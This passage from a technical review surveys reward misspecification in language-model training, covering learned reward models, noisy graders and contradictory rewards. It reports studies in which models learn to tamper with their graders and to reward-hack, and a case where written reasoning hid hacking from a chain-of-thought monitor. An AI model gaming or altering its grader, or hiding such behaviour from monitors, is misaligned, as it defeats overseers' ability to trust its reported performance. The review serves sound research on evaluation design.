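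On the task with the forbidden tile and the absent supervisor, where the reward has a scope error over cases, the visible reward rose sharply early in training and then levelled off as the models settled on the shortcut. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model, which hadn't finished training, had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

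Before training, both models had hidden rewards below −50 because they could barely do the task. Training raised this true reward a great deal and the proxy somewhat more. Relative to the untrained models, the gaps are therefore not reward hacking, and the larger model did better than the smaller one on the hidden reward. Both models still failed to learn the rule that the designers cared about.

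### How far "domain" can stretch

Language-model experiments fit the scope type if a reward's domain can include inputs, conversation turns, lines of output and effects, as well as places and hours. The proxy should still measure the right quantity somewhere, because otherwise every missing concern would count as a scope error with an empty domain. Sokoban's visible reward doesn't penalise irreversible pushes anywhere, so the missing penalty is better described as an omission. It would be a scope error if the reward penalised those pushes in one room but not in another.

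| Domain | What the proxy counts | What the true reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Six tested behaviours | All ten behaviours |
| Time | A rating when the conversation ends | The same rating once the outcome is known |
| Output | Errors in the last line of a proof | Errors in every line |
| Effects | Damage to the files named in the task | Damage to any file |

A reward that checks too little is easiest to build and verify in code, because deleting a test changes the proxy without changing what a correct program should do. Using two existing test suites is less reliable. MBPP+ is not simply a wider version of MBPP, since the two share no tests on 313 of 378 tasks. Many of the programs that Zhang's audit didn't confirm as wrong had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Starting with one carefully checked suite and removing tests from it avoids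 most of these problems.

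## Language-model failures the three types do not cover

Some language-model failures fit none of the three types well, or involve no identifiable difference between the proxy and the true reward. An experimenter who deletes tests from a suite knows exactly what that difference is, but a learned reward model has errors that nobody has located. A grader can also make random mistakes, a model can tamper with its grader, and a reward can favour the opposite of what the prompt asks for.

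### Learned reward models

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Developers train it on a limited set of comparisons, then use its score as the reward for a language model. It has no written terms to match with a list of desiderata. It usually predicts well for responses like those in its training data. Its worst errors tend to be on responses unlike those, where nobody has compared its scores with people's preferences.

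Laidlaw and colleagues imitated this situation by taking a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The two correlated positively over the responses of the original language model, which had a true score of 16.37. After training on the proxy with no penalty for departing from the original model, the median true score was 9.16. They attribute the drop to the trained model writing responses that the original model would almost never write, for which the correlation broke down. With a well-chosen penalty, training on the same proxy raised the true score to 16.94, so the smaller reward model did contain useful information.

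Liu, Sun and Zheng call this a scope error. In the notation used for the three types, a learned reward looks more like

1_D·φ + (1 − 1_D)·ψ

where D is the set of responses similar to the training data, φ is what people want, and ψ is whatever the network happens to compute elsewhere. A plain scope error has no second term, so leaving D can spare an agent a cost but can't earn it anything. Here ψ can be very high, which gives the agent a positive reason to leave. The error is therefore a substitution that applies only outside D. That description is accurate but of little practical use, because the experimenter knows neither D nor ψ.

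Early measurements suggested that this kind of failure is gradual. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. It measured optimization by KL divergence, which is how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the damage also varied smoothly with the size of the reward model and depended only weakly on the size of the language model. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, too few to rule out a phase transition.

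Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. If people have made M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true reward over the starting model satisfies

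gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This limit holds however the comparisons are used. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1/2, doubling it requires going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The square-root law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in true reward. It describes how much improvement the data can support, but not how steeply the true reward falls beyond that point. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might stop holding once models became able to manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 could not do.

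### Random mistakes by a grader

A grader that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers it rejects. If the mistakes are random, a model that answers correctly with probability a earns an average reward of

FPR + J·a, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If J is positive, the average reward rises with accuracy, so the noisy reward ranks all models in the same order as the true reward and isn't misspecified. No weight, measure or domain has changed. If J is negative, the order reverses.

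Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict a threshold at J = 0. In the simplest version of their model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer to a prompt changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/s)·p²(1 − p)²

where s is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0 training has no direction.

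They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the grader's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8 percent of new problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
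| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The drop between the last two rows is as sharp as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that noise with a positive J only slows learning, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

Rad and colleagues call the threshold a phase transition, but it separates better graders from worse ones, whereas Pan and colleagues' transitions in the traffic and COVID experiments separate weaker agents from stronger ones. In the model, a KL penalty also makes final accuracy change smoothly around J = 0 instead of jumping.

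Working graders appear to be well above the threshold. Gupta and Joshi (2026) collect measured error rates in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, and J can be calculated directly from these rates.

| Grader | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as checker, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
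| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, scientific criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

These figures are less reassuring than they look because, even with random errors, the outcome depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final mathematics score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

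Most real errors aren't random either. A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time, so, as Zhang notes, the mistake never averages out. Suppose a grader's only mistake is to accept any wrong answer that contains a certain word. If 1 percent of wrong answers contain the word before training, J is 0.99. If the model then learns to use the word every time, the grader accepts every answer and J falls to zero, a drop that can't be predicted from the first measurement.

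Egashira and colleagues found two better predictors in their experiments with flawed verifiers. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over responses containing trigger t

A* is the advantage a response would have under a perfect grader, so C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average. Common triggers tended to cause collapse if C(t) was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) usually became rarer and did no harm.

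Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing collapse took one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

The three types can describe some of a grader's systematic mistakes, such as these word triggers, and only its random mistakes fall entirely outside these types.

### Interference with the grader

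A language model that works as an agent may be able to change the files or software that grade it. The reward rule can then fail even if it exactly matches the true reward as written, because the designer checked it with the grader in its original state. Once the model changes the grader, the score no longer measures the output.

When a model tampers with its grader, removing its access to the grader is a more direct repair than adding a penalty for damaging it. The missing penalty is a flaw in the reward if the designer cares about such damage for its own sake. The failure could also be called ontological, since the score now measures something else, but a new measure wouldn't help if the model could tamper with that too.

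Two studies followed this behaviour through training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with an exploitable grader and scored the model with a sounder grader. They also questioned saved versions of the model about fixed solutions and had judges rate the answers.

| Approximate training step | What first passed the researchers' threshold |
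|---|---|
| 27 | Assessing whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | Predicting what the grader will accept |
| 103 | Reasoning about how to exploit the difference |
| 164 | Sustained hacking, in at least a quarter of solutions |

The pass rate under the sounder grader peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and ended at 0.12, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. True performance began to fall about sixty steps before the official onset of hacking, in part because partially correct solutions became more common first. The onset step depends on the researchers' threshold, so a plot of both scores is more informative than a single step number.

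The questioning helped predict later hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, those with high ratings on all three kinds of reasoning hacked 37 percent of the time twenty steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low ratings.

Beigi and colleagues also switched one run to the true reward at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40 to 6 percent within twenty steps and later to 3 percent. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. An experimenter who repairs a grader mid-run therefore shouldn't treat the model as if it had never been trained with the flawed version.

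Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters permission to alter their grader, without prompting them to use it. For about ten steps, the models often tried to interfere with the grader but mostly failed. They then turned to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they began interfering again. This time they succeeded, and interference dominated the rest of training. Someone who checked only at step 20 would have concluded that the hacking had stopped. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

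Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could get by solving problems correctly. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems and never returned to hacking on them, but Llama-3.2-3B did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. The same access to a grader can therefore lead to different results on easy and hard problems.

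In both studies, the failures emerge during training. Wu and Tang's two models are too close in size to show whether interference also appears suddenly as models grow.

### Rewards that contradict the task

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three language models on rewards that conflict with their prompts. They trained control models on the true rewards. The hack rate is the share of responses that meet the study's definition of hacking for a given task, and the table gives the range across the three models.

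| Task | True reward | Reward used in training | Hack rate, controls | Hack rate, contradictory reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit | 0 | 1.00 |
| Judging | Score two equally good responses equally | Favour the one from Gemini over the one from Claude | 0 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Coding | Pass all ten tests | Pass at least one test and fail at least one | 0.11–0.15 | 0.59–0.67 |

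Across all tasks, the hack rate averaged 0.87 with the contradictory rewards and 0.05 in the controls. The "hacks" in the coding controls are ordinary programs with a bug, so the label alone doesn't show that a reward caused the behaviour.

The coding reward resembles an incomplete test suite, but it isn't a plain scope error. With tests missing, a fully correct program still earns full reward. Here it earns nothing:

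| Tests passed | True reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Adding tests wouldn't repair this reward, because a program that passed them all would still earn zero. The simpler word-limit reward equals 1 minus the true reward, so algebraically it is a weight with the wrong sign. Pan and colleagues define misweighting by relative importance, so one would have to stretch that type to cover a negative weight, which turns a goal into something to avoid.

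Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation test excludes both of these rewards as proxies. The training reward P and the true reward R can never both be 1, so the average of P·R is zero and their covariance is

0 − (average of P)·(average of R)

which can't be positive under any base policy.

The judging reward can pass the same test. If a is the score given to the Gemini response, the true reward is 1 − |a − 0.5| and the training reward is 1 − |a − 0.9|. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the true reward falls and the training reward rises, but below 0.5 both rise with a. They would be perfectly correlated for a base policy that gave only scores of 0.1 and 0.5. The training reward is best described as the true reward with an added preference for one family of models.

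A training reward that contradicts the true reward can do harm without any threshold. In the writing task, each gain in training reward is an equal loss of true reward, so the true reward falls as soon as training starts to work. In the coding task, a model that fails every test can first learn to pass some without lowering the true reward. Model size made little difference in either task. The hack rates for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b were both 1.00 in writing, and were 0.67 and 0.61 in coding. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast for rewards based on lists of criteria. Reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less damage.

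The models' written reasoning is a poor indicator of which reward they were trained on. Some responses were three times the word limit even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. A monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of hacking responses on average.

### Other ways to sort the failures

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by why a proxy diverges from its goal under optimization. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises their four variants of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some error. In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. In the causal variant, the two are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone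 games the proxy.

With regressional error, outputs tend to be worse than their high proxy scores suggest, but optimizing the proxy still improves them. If the proxy score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, then an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Choosing a higher-scoring output still helps, but the expected gain is half the increase in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) associates the extremal variant with a sharp change as a system is scaled up, which makes the failure harder to anticipate. This is the clearest prediction of sudden failure in any of these classifications, but the evidence is mixed. Learned reward models fail mainly on unusual outputs, as in the extremal variant, yet Gao and colleagues found smooth curves. Gao and colleagues also expected causal errors to look like regressional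 ones in their experiments, and their scaling laws did not cover adversarial errors.

A second approach is to study how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. If very large errors are more common, so that the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs.

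*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this to training with a KL penalty. If large errors are rare enough (light tails), loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. With heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the original model.

An invented example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², so one output in 10¹² has an error of at least a million. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.22, but its average proxy reward rises by at least 10,000. If the errors were normally distributed, outputs that rare would have errors of about 7 standard deviations, and the same policy would raise the average proxy reward by about 0.07 standard deviations.

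Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward models were consistent with light tails, though later sources of reward could differ. Their theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify when failure begins. Also, a policy that performs no better or worse than the original model hasn't hacked its reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Wang and colleagues predict that as models become more capable, they move up the survey's four levels of exploitation, from surface features to the environment. More capable models would then fail in new ways, but the survey gives no capability threshold for this. Wu and Tang's results count against a strict order, since fairly small models tried to alter their grader from the first training step.

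Dharna and colleagues separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. This distinction indicates whether to fix the reward or the environment, but it does not predict sudden failure.

| Classification | Learned reward error | Random noise | Interference | Contradictory reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of Goodhart's law | Extremal | Regressional | Adversarial | No clear place |
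| Tails of the error | Light or heavy | Light, since each error is at most 1 | No clear place | No clear place |
| Levels of exploitation | Features or evaluator | No clear place | Environment | No clear place |
| Signal or environment | Signal | No clear place | Environment | Signal |

For graders that accept or reject, Gupta and Joshi's division of errors predicts more about training than the three types do. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger do limited or gradual harm. The division doesn't predict whether a collapse will be abrupt.

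### A record sheet

No single classification covers every case, so a language-model experiment needs several entries. The sheet below shows those entries for two of the experiments above.

| Entry | What to record | Yan and Hewitt, coding | Wu and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | One of the three types, omission, addition, contradiction or none | Contradiction | None while the grader is intact |
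| Grader | What produces the training score, its version and settings, and what produces the true score | Ten tests per problem for both, with different rules | Unit tests, with a separate check for interference |
| Source of error | Written in by the experimenter, already present, learned from data, random, or created by the model | Written in | Created by the model |
| Access to the grader | Whether the model can see it, query it or change it | Submits a solution | Can change it |
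| Axis varied | What changed between runs or over time, and what stayed fixed | Training reward, base model | Training steps, difficulty, limit on correct solutions |

The source-of-error entry should include the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend this because a grader's accuracy can change as the outputs do. They cite a grader that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. A small initial audit can also miss an exploit. If a trigger appears in one output in a thousand, a sample of 500 has about a 61 percent chance of containing none.

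The last entry should name the model family even if it stays fixed. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. In one of those 44, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but the gain from random rewards didn't carry over to other families. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the benchmark. A run with random rewards is a useful control because it shows how much of an improvement would have occurred whatever the grader measured.
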